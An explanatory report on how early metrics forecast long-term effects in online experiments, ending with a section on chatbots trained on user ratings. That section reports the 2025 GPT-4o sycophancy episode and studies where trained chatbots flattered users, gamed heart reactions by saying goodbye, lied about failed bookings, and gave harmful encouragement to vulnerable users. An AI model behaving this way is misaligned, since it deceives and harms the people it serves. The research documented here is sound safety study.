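Few versions deserve a launch, so a company that launched nothing would agree with the two-month results about 90% of the time, which makes the forecasts' 95% less impressive. A company that followed the forecasts would have missed about a third of the good versions. About a fifth of the versions it launched would have shown no clear benefit after two months, but none would have been significantly worse.

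Some of the disagreement is due to chance in the two-month results. If a version's true effect is just large enough to be significant, the same two-month test would miss it half the time. On the other hand, agreement is made more likely because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and because both results come from the same members, so a lucky draw of members affects both.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running shorter tests makes up for the good versions those tests miss. A company that finds 65% of the good versions needs about 54% more tests to find as many as before, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks allows up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra tests cost little and are as promising as the existing ones.

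Other companies also report that reversals are rare. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Google found that the short-term effect is usually in the same direction as the long-term one.

The workshop participants therefore considered a simple autosurrogate hard to beat. They mostly judged it by whether early and late results agreed in direction or significance, an easier standard than accuracy. GAIN's early effect on employment, for example, had the right sign but was nearly twice the nine-year effect. Some targets have no useful early version. A one-week test can't measure monthly use, and few travellers book a trip in any given week. The participants also warned against relying on autosurrogates for new products, radical changes, and revenue where it conflicts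 with engagement.

### Early results that changed direction

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the exceptions, drawing on an earlier workshop. A third comes from a Facebook team's account of its own experiment, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Sigerson and colleagues add a fourth, from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

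| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users | After one month, activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
| Facebook sent only a few, highly relevant notifications | Use of Facebook fell | After a year, use was higher |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time was higher |
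| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users gradually came back less often |

In each case, the company changed the quality of what people saw, and the early metric measured their activity. Activity can rise because a product has got worse, as when a Bing user has to search again. Clickbait and frequent notifications also bring extra visits immediately, but users may take months to decide that those visits are not worth their time. Many participants in the earlier workshop had also seen in their own data that low-quality items often had higher predicted engagement.

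An invented example shows how long such a reversal can stay hidden. Suppose clickbait adds 0.5% to activity immediately, while users' growing distrust reduces activity by an amount that approaches 1%:

effect after t months = 0.5% − 1% × (1 − e^(−t/12)).

The effect is about +0.4% after one month, zero after eight months and −0.4% after two years. A six-month test would still show a gain. A surrogate index built only from clicks and visits would probably miss the reversal too, because the early signals do not reflect the distrust.

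Measuring satisfaction might reveal a long-term effect sooner. The Facebook team kept its experiment running because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the service more. At the earlier workshop, five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, asking for example whether a post was worth the user's time. Few users answer, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2.

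The public evidence for these reversals is limited. The early Facebook figure comes from an internal company document, and the later result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. As the two workshop papers relate them, none of these accounts includes a margin of error or the size of the later effect, so they show that reversals can happen but are little help in estimating how large they are.

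### Ads that cost more listening each month

Pandora's advertising experiment, mentioned in the discussion of job training, is one of the best-documented long tests. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the company varied the advertising that almost 35 million listeners heard (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six advertising breaks an hour on their phones, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% of listeners stayed on the existing schedule. Pandora could not always find a suitable ad, so the groups' averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

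More ads reduced listening from the start, and the effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. At first, a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening hours by about 0.02%. By the end, it reduced them by 0.07%. A test lasting a month or two would therefore have given an estimate with the right sign but could have understated the long-term effect by a factor of three.

The effect grew slowly because it depended mainly on habits. Only 18% of the final reduction came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. How long a company has to wait therefore depends on the target metric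 as well as the change being tested.

Goli and colleagues also used the first experiment to check what Pandora would have concluded without it. They compared the randomised results with estimates from the 18 million listeners on the existing schedule, who heard different amounts of advertising for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Effect in the final month | Randomised groups | Ordinary listeners | Ordinary listeners, with controls |
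|---|---|---|---|
| Listening hours, per extra ad an hour | −2.1% | −3.5% | −6.3% |
| Listening hours, per extra two-ad break an hour | −4.1% | +1.4% | −4.0% |
| Share with a paid subscription, per extra ad an hour (percentage points) | +0.145 | −0.097 | −0.145 |

The controls included age, postcode and earlier listening, yet they made two of the three estimates worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen for many hours run out of ads, so they hear fewer per hour, which makes advertising appear to reduce listening more than it does. Two-ad breaks appear to increase listening, probably because the people advertisers most want to reach also listen more.

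Hidden causes can bias a surrogate index fitted to ordinary users' data in the same way that they biased these estimates. The experiment is not a direct test of such an index, though, because the estimates were not forecasts from early signals. For subscriptions, the bias reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Pandora would have concluded that more ads put people off subscribing, when in fact more ads persuaded some of them to pay for the version without ads.

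### Which experiments run long

It is hard to say how common reversals are, because companies don't choose at random which experiments to continue. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effect is very large in either direction, and reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Because platforms are especially quick to stop changes that look bad, they have less long-term evidence on negative effects than on positive ones.

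This selection can hide both kinds of reversal. Under a normal launch rule, YouTube would have abandoned its demotion of tabloid-style videos after three weeks and never seen watch time recover. A change that resembles clickbait looks good early, so the company gives it to everyone and then has no comparison group to detect the later loss. Facebook found its reversal only because it had kept a random group of users on the weaker ranking for two years.

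The participants thought that published accounts overstate how often reversals happen, because surprising results are more interesting to write about. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many reversals companies never observe. The Netflix comparison is less prone to this publication bias because it covers 200 tests. However, it ends at 63 days. At that point, the reversal in the invented clickbait example would still be six months away, and Pandora's effect was still well short of its final size. The comparison therefore supports using two weeks of data to predict results at two months, but provides little evidence about predicting results at two years.

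### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

When they had enough past experiments, the participants preferred to use them to learn how early effects relate to late ones. As in the comparison across medical trials, the analyst estimates each experiment's effect on the signal, α, and on the target metric, β, then regresses β on α. The slope converts the early effect in a new experiment into a forecast of its effect on the target metric. Because each experiment assigns users at random, the true effects don't depend on how keen the users already were.

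The estimated effects do, however, because chance never divides users perfectly evenly. If a few more keen users land in the treatment group, both clicks and retention will be higher there, even if the treatment does nothing. Write u for the chance error in α and v for the chance error in β. With many experiments, the slope approaches

[Cov(α, β) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(α) + Var(u)],

where Var is the variance across experiments and Cov the covariance. If the true effects are small compared with the errors, the slope mostly reflects the relation between clicks and retention among ordinary users, which is the bias that the experiments were supposed to remove.

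In a placebo experiment, the analyst takes the users from a past experiment, ignores which version they received, and randomly divides them again into a pretend treatment group and a pretend control group, so the true effects are zero. The analyst repeats this for many experiments and plots the estimated effects on clicks against those on retention. Sigerson and colleagues explain that the plot will still show a strong relation, which comes entirely from shared chance errors.

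The website example from the discussion of job training shows how large the bias can be. There, each extra weekly click causes 1 more percentage point of retention, but ordinary data suggest 4 points. Suppose the site's past changes acted on retention only through clicks, and that their true effects on weekly clicks had a standard deviation of about 0.028 across experiments. The regression would give these slopes:

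| Experiments used | Estimated retention gain per extra click (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Placebo experiments of any size | 4.0 |
| 10,000 users each | 3.4 |
| 40,000 users each | 2.5 |
| 160,000 users each | 1.6 |
| 4 million users each | 1.03 |

Larger experiments help, but adding more of the same size doesn't, because each one has the same kind of error. The size of each experiment is constrained because a platform has a limited number of users to divide among its tests.

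### Splitting each experiment

An easier remedy is to divide the users in each experiment at random into two halves, A and B, each with its own treatment and control groups. The analyst estimates the effect on clicks from half A and the effect on retention from half B. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance errors are independent. If half A's treatment group happens to contain more keen users, this does not affect the estimate from half B. In placebo experiments, the relation between the two estimates disappears.

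This removes the shared error but leaves ordinary error in the estimated effect on clicks, which pulls the slope towards zero. With 40,000 users per experiment, a regression of half B's retention effects on half A's click effects would give a slope of about 0.33. That is a sensible weight for forecasting from a new experiment with 20,000 users, because much of any measured effect on clicks in such a small test is luck. It is too low as an estimate of what a real extra click does. For that, the analyst can use clicks from both halves:

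slope = Cov(clicks in A, retention in B) / Cov(clicks in A, clicks in B).

Errors in A are independent of errors in B, so neither covariance contains shared error, and with enough experiments the ratio approaches the true value of 1.

Economists would call half A's effect on clicks an instrument, meaning a source of variation in the signal that is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a team at Meta used experiments as instruments in work published in 2026. The team built a model to predict the long-term effects of new experiments and limited the weights on the signals to keep the model from fitting noise.

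Other remedies also have drawbacks. An analyst can use only the experiments with the strongest effects, where chance matters less, but the relation between early and late effects may be different for unusually large effects. Dropping noisy signals makes the regression more stable but causes bias if the treatment affects the long-term outcome partly through one of them. Netflix has developed estimators that measure the shared error and adjust for it. Like splitting, many of these remedies need more data than each experiment's average results.

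All of them also need enough relevant experiments. To learn from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as signals, and many have fewer. The experiments should also be of the same kind as the change being evaluated. A relation learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a change in ranking, and it may also fail once teams start designing changes to move the signal.

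### Pooling 196 experiments at DoorDash

*Many Hands Make Light Work*, a paper from October 2026, proposes a way to choose which past experiments to learn from. Its data cover 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, most with several metrics. The aim is to forecast the treatment effect on day 55 using only the first 20 days. The method, called Experiment Reservoir Surrogate, works as follows:

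1. For each metric in each past experiment, it records the average treatment effect on each day. It does not need records of individual users.
2. For a new experiment, it finds the past cases whose early effects followed the most similar path. The DoorDash analysis rescaled the effects first, so that it matched the shape of the path rather than its size.
3. Among those cases, it fits a linear regression of the day-55 effect on the early daily effects.
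4. It applies the regression to the new experiment.

The DoorDash data contain evidence against the assumptions behind a standard surrogate index. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relations were linear, the relation between early and later values would be the same for the control group's average as for the treatment effect. The two relations differed, and a difference this large would arise by chance in only about 2 in 100,000 tests. In a second test, covering about 1,000 metrics, the 50 most similar past cases followed a significantly different relation from the rest for about 77% of metrics, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Metrics from the same experiment overlap, so the results are not independent, but they do support learning from similar experiments instead of from all of them.

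To test accuracy, the team fitted the method on the earliest 50 to 140 experiments and forecast the 50 that came next. This is a realistic test because a company also has to forecast new experiments from old ones. The method had smaller errors than two simplified versions of the surrogate index. The team could not compare it with the full index, which needs individual records.

The paper's theory assumes that each experiment is so large that chance errors don't matter. If they do matter, the test could overstate the method's accuracy. The early effects and the day-55 effect are measured on the same users, so a forecast can do well partly by predicting their shared error. Such a forecast would seem to work even in placebo experiments, where there is no effect to predict. The team could remove this doubt by splitting the users, forecasting from one half and checking the result in the other.

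### Changes that keep acting

A launched product change is usually permanent, which conflicts with the surrogacy assumption. Two Pandora listeners might listen identically in the first month, but one will hear five ads an hour for the next 20 months and the other fewer than three. Surrogacy requires their expected listening to be the same after the first month. But the extra ads will continue to drive the first listener away, and the early signals can only reflect the ads heard so far.

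A simple model shows the size of the error. Suppose each month of extra advertising directly reduces listening by 0.6%, and two thirds of any reduction carries over to the next month through habit. Write τₜ for the reduction in month t. Then

τₜ = (2/3) · τₜ₋₁ + 0.6%.

| Month | Reduction if the extra ads stop after one month | Reduction if they continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 1.00% |
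| 6 | 0.08% | 1.64% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 1.79% |

An index fitted to past users would have captured only the carry-over, meaning that people who listen a little less this month tend to listen a little less next month. From the first month's data, it would forecast that the effect will nearly vanish within a year, but the effect triples, as it did in the experiment.

The same model can be used to estimate the final reduction from the first two months of the test, when the reduction was 0.6% and then 1.0%. If the direct effect accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the second month's reduction, the other 0.4 are carry-over. The carry-over fraction is then 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the final reduction is 0.6% / (1 − 2/3), or 1.8%. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus proposed a more general method of this kind in 2024. *Many Hands Make Light Work* describes their method as extrapolating across time on the assumption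 that what happens next depends only on the user's present state, and that this dependence doesn't change. The method would fail if users were slowly losing trust in a way that their recorded state did not show.

Surrogates learned from past experiments are less exposed to this problem because those experiments usually tested lasting changes too, so their late effects already include the result of continued exposure. A slope can also be right on average when part of the effect bypasses the signals, as long as that part is unrelated to the effect on the signals across experiments. The forecast for any one experiment will still be off by whatever part of its effect bypasses the signals.

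Even a long experiment may not measure the effect of a single permanent change. Companies often keep improving the version under test, and a recommendation algorithm changes as it learns from new data, so the result after a year reflects a sequence of versions. The users in the experiment may also differ from the people the launch will reach. Daily users are certain to appear in a seven-day test, but someone who opens the app once a month has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing. If occasional users respond differently, collecting more data on daily users will not reveal it.

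### Right decisions and right sizes

An early metric can lead to the right decision while giving a poor estimate of the effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that a test of notification badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run. If the badges have no drawbacks, Pinterest should launch them in either case. But if the company is comparing them with another feature that adds a steady 4%, the early figure would wrongly favour the badges.

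The same applies to harmful effects. Suppose Pandora would accept one more ad an hour only if it reduced listening by less than 1%. Pandora would add the ad based on the early results, which imply a reduction of about 0.6%, even though the eventual reduction is about 2%. Because the early and late effects have the same sign, this case would be recorded as a success if only reversals were counted.

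Netflix's *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares decision rules by adding up the long-term effects of everything that each rule would have launched. The calculation has to guard against error shared by the early and long-term metrics. In placebo experiments with 40,000 users on the example website, a rule that launched every version with a significant rise in clicks would appear to gain about 0.26 percentage points of retention per launch, although the true gain is zero. The remedy is cross-validation, which uses some of the data to choose what to launch and the rest to measure the benefit.

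Netflix applied this to 123 past tests, mostly of changes to its recommendations. It compared its existing decision metric with a new one that combined several early measures, using weights learned from past experiments. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This is good evidence for choosing the new metric over the old one in similar tests, whether or not it accurately predicts the size of each effect.

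The best metric also depends on the size of the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues cite later Netflix work on this point, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), where "north star" is the industry's name for the target metric. An early proxy may respond clearly but match the target imperfectly, while the target is exactly what the company wants but very noisy. Suppose a proxy has almost no noise and accounts for 49% of the variation in true long-term effects between experiments, while the measured target accounts for only 20% in a test with 100,000 users. The proxy is the better guide in that test. With 1.6 million users, the target's noise variance falls by a factor of 16, and the measured target accounts for 80%. A company that runs tests of both sizes should give the proxy more weight in the small ones.

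The workshop participants tended to prefer simple metrics, even to more elaborate indices that might be less biased, because they found that managers want to know why a metric moved and lose trust in one that nobody can explain. Two organisations that used indices fitted to observational data reported that these usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results. But neither agreement on launches nor a narrow confidence interval shows that the estimated effects are the right size. The participants agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without some long experiments, and that even a few are often worth running, although they keep a better version from some users for months.

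## A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

As Sigerson and colleagues note, companies that run chatbots face the same problem as other online platforms, except that they test changes to a language model or its instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Early ratings were good, but the new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. Training on the signal may itself have weakened its link to the outcome, whereas in the earlier cases the link failed because of the drug, the users or changing conditions.

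### The update of April 2025

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

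Before the launch, the model generally did well in offline evaluations on prepared test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and had no launch test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, adds that one version had won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned against releasing it.

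The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

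OpenAI could directly observe what the update contained, how it did in tests and how it behaved after release, but had to infer the cause of the problem. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller account of 2 May was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift larger. Neither account compares the model with one trained without the ratings. The case therefore shows that a harmful update can get good early ratings, but not how much of the harm came from training on user ratings.

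### How training changes what a rating means

In the factored model, θ(thumbs-up) is the average lasting benefit of answers that receive a thumbs-up. A company can estimate this average from ordinary conversations, but training then changes which answers receive a thumbs-up.

In this invented example, an answer has lasting benefit if the user would still say a month later that it had helped. For each kind of answer, the chance of lasting benefit is the same whether or not the user gave a thumbs-up.

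| Kind of answer | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance of lasting benefit | Answers per 1,000 before training | Answers per 1,000 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 80% | 600 | 400 |
| Poor | 5% | 10% | 380 | 100 |
| Flattering | 40% | 10% | 20 | 500 |

Before training, 67% of answers with a thumbs-up bring lasting benefit, compared with 49% of the others, so the rating is a useful signal. Training nearly doubles the number of thumbs-ups, from 147 to 285. Using the old θ, the company would forecast that the share of all answers with lasting benefit rises from 52% to 54%, but it falls to 38%. Only 30% of answers with a thumbs-up now bring lasting benefit, compared with 41% of answers without one.

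The surrogacy assumption was false from the start, because a thumbs-up for a sound answer predicted a much better long-term outcome than a thumbs-up for a flattering one. This did little harm while flattery was rare, but training made flattery common because flattering answers earned the most thumbs-ups.

This differs from drift with an outside cause, such as the bookshop's one-tap save button, which would change what a save means whatever the shop recommended. In the chatbot example, θ would have stayed at 67% if the company had stopped training. Outside drift can also move θ in either direction, while training on a rating tends to lower it by favouring answers that earn more approval than their benefit justifies. Even the bandit guarantees that allow any pattern of change don't cover this case, because they assume the learner's choices can't affect the pattern.

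Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers that agree with the mistake than for answers that correct it.

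Suppose 2% of answers are flattering, and each gets 1 point more reward than any non-flattering answer. Training with β = 1 raises their share to about 5%, and training with β = 4 raises it to about 53%. Training can therefore make a rare kind of answer the most common one, even if its ratings stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues also tested reward models, which are programs that learn to predict people's preferences. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had the models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. When the team generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common for those questions and less common for the rest. Stronger optimisation is therefore harmful only where the reward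 favours the wrong answer.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a less reliable guide once people optimise for it, with or without machine learning. Sigerson and colleagues report an example of "metric gaming" from their workshop. A platform might find that past changes that raised engagement at seven days also raised it at 60 days. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, it can raise the seven-day measure without making the product more useful. Predictions based on the past changes would then overstate engagement at 60 days.

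### Experiments with user feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The signal looked promising under ordinary conditions. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The team also built a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot not optimised for hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of heart reactions.

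They then trained three versions with different weights on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

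Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user had not finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The 95% interval for the smaller increase in hearts runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent although many came from the same users. The live test measured hearts, not retention, so it doesn't show whether hearts still predicted retention after training.

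In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did measure the later outcome, in a simulated shop. They trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the required resolution. Another language model played the customer during training, and the team then tested both chatbots with 200 people. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

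| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with benefit for the chatbot trained on later ratings, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. A study of this size could miss a weak correlation, but we would expect this result if training had made immediate ratings less informative.

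It is less clear how strongly real users favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. For invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points overall, and for invalid moral claims people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The risk therefore depends on who gives the ratings and what the service asks them to judge.

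Much sycophancy also arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Every score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This weakens the case for blaming human ratings for sycophancy in general, but it is less relevant to the GPT-4o update, which made an already trained model noticeably more sycophantic.

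Users may also dislike heavy flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made a series of economic decisions, some with help from a chatbot. People found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Training on such ratings might therefore increase flattery only up to a point, at least for this kind of task.

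But a check on the average benefit of a thumbs-up could easily miss harm to a small group of vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users seeking emotional support. Only 2% of these users rewarded harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with the rest. Real people may give fewer such cues.

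### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to use signals closer to the lasting benefit. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. But return visits are another proxy, and if the New York Times investigation is right, users also returned more often to the flattering version. Adding a signal helps little if flattery raises that signal too.

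Ratings given after the outcome are harder to inflate. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating. The outcome is easy to simulate when the question is whether a television meets a requirement, but much harder when it is whether advice about a marriage will prove good.

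A company can also refit θ regularly as delayed outcomes arrive. In the invented example, this would reveal the problem but not solve it. With the new θ, the formula gives poor answers a value of 0.41, sound answers 0.39 and flattering answers 0.37, so further training would favour poor answers. Because the rating alone can't distinguish help from flattery, the company would need another signal that can, or a separate correction for each kind of answer, like the one Mann and colleagues used for individual items. Also, if benefit takes a month to appear and the company retrains weekly, its latest estimate of θ describes a model about four versions old.

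Keeping a random group of users on the old model for several months would reveal harm that the ratings miss but, as in other long experiments, the comparison would measure the combined effect of successive updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a six-month comparison would include two or three of them.

Another approach is to limit how far training can move a model from the one that produced the original data. Developers usually do this with a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a smaller β means a stronger penalty. In the earlier example, flattery stays at 5% with β = 1, compared with 53% with β = 4, but the stronger penalty also limits useful changes. Han and colleagues used such a penalty, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often. They found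 that trying several weights on hearts and avoiding the highest was effective.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective penalty that applies only to answers that agree with a user's mistake and is just large enough to stop them becoming more common. In the example, the penalty would be 1 point, which cancels the extra reward for flattery. They prove that this prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they did not test it in training. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that program's errors.

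Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change even in their most harmful models.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. That judgement is slower and less precise than millions of ratings, but it can reveal problems that the ratings reward, as long as the company doesn't also train the model to please the testers.
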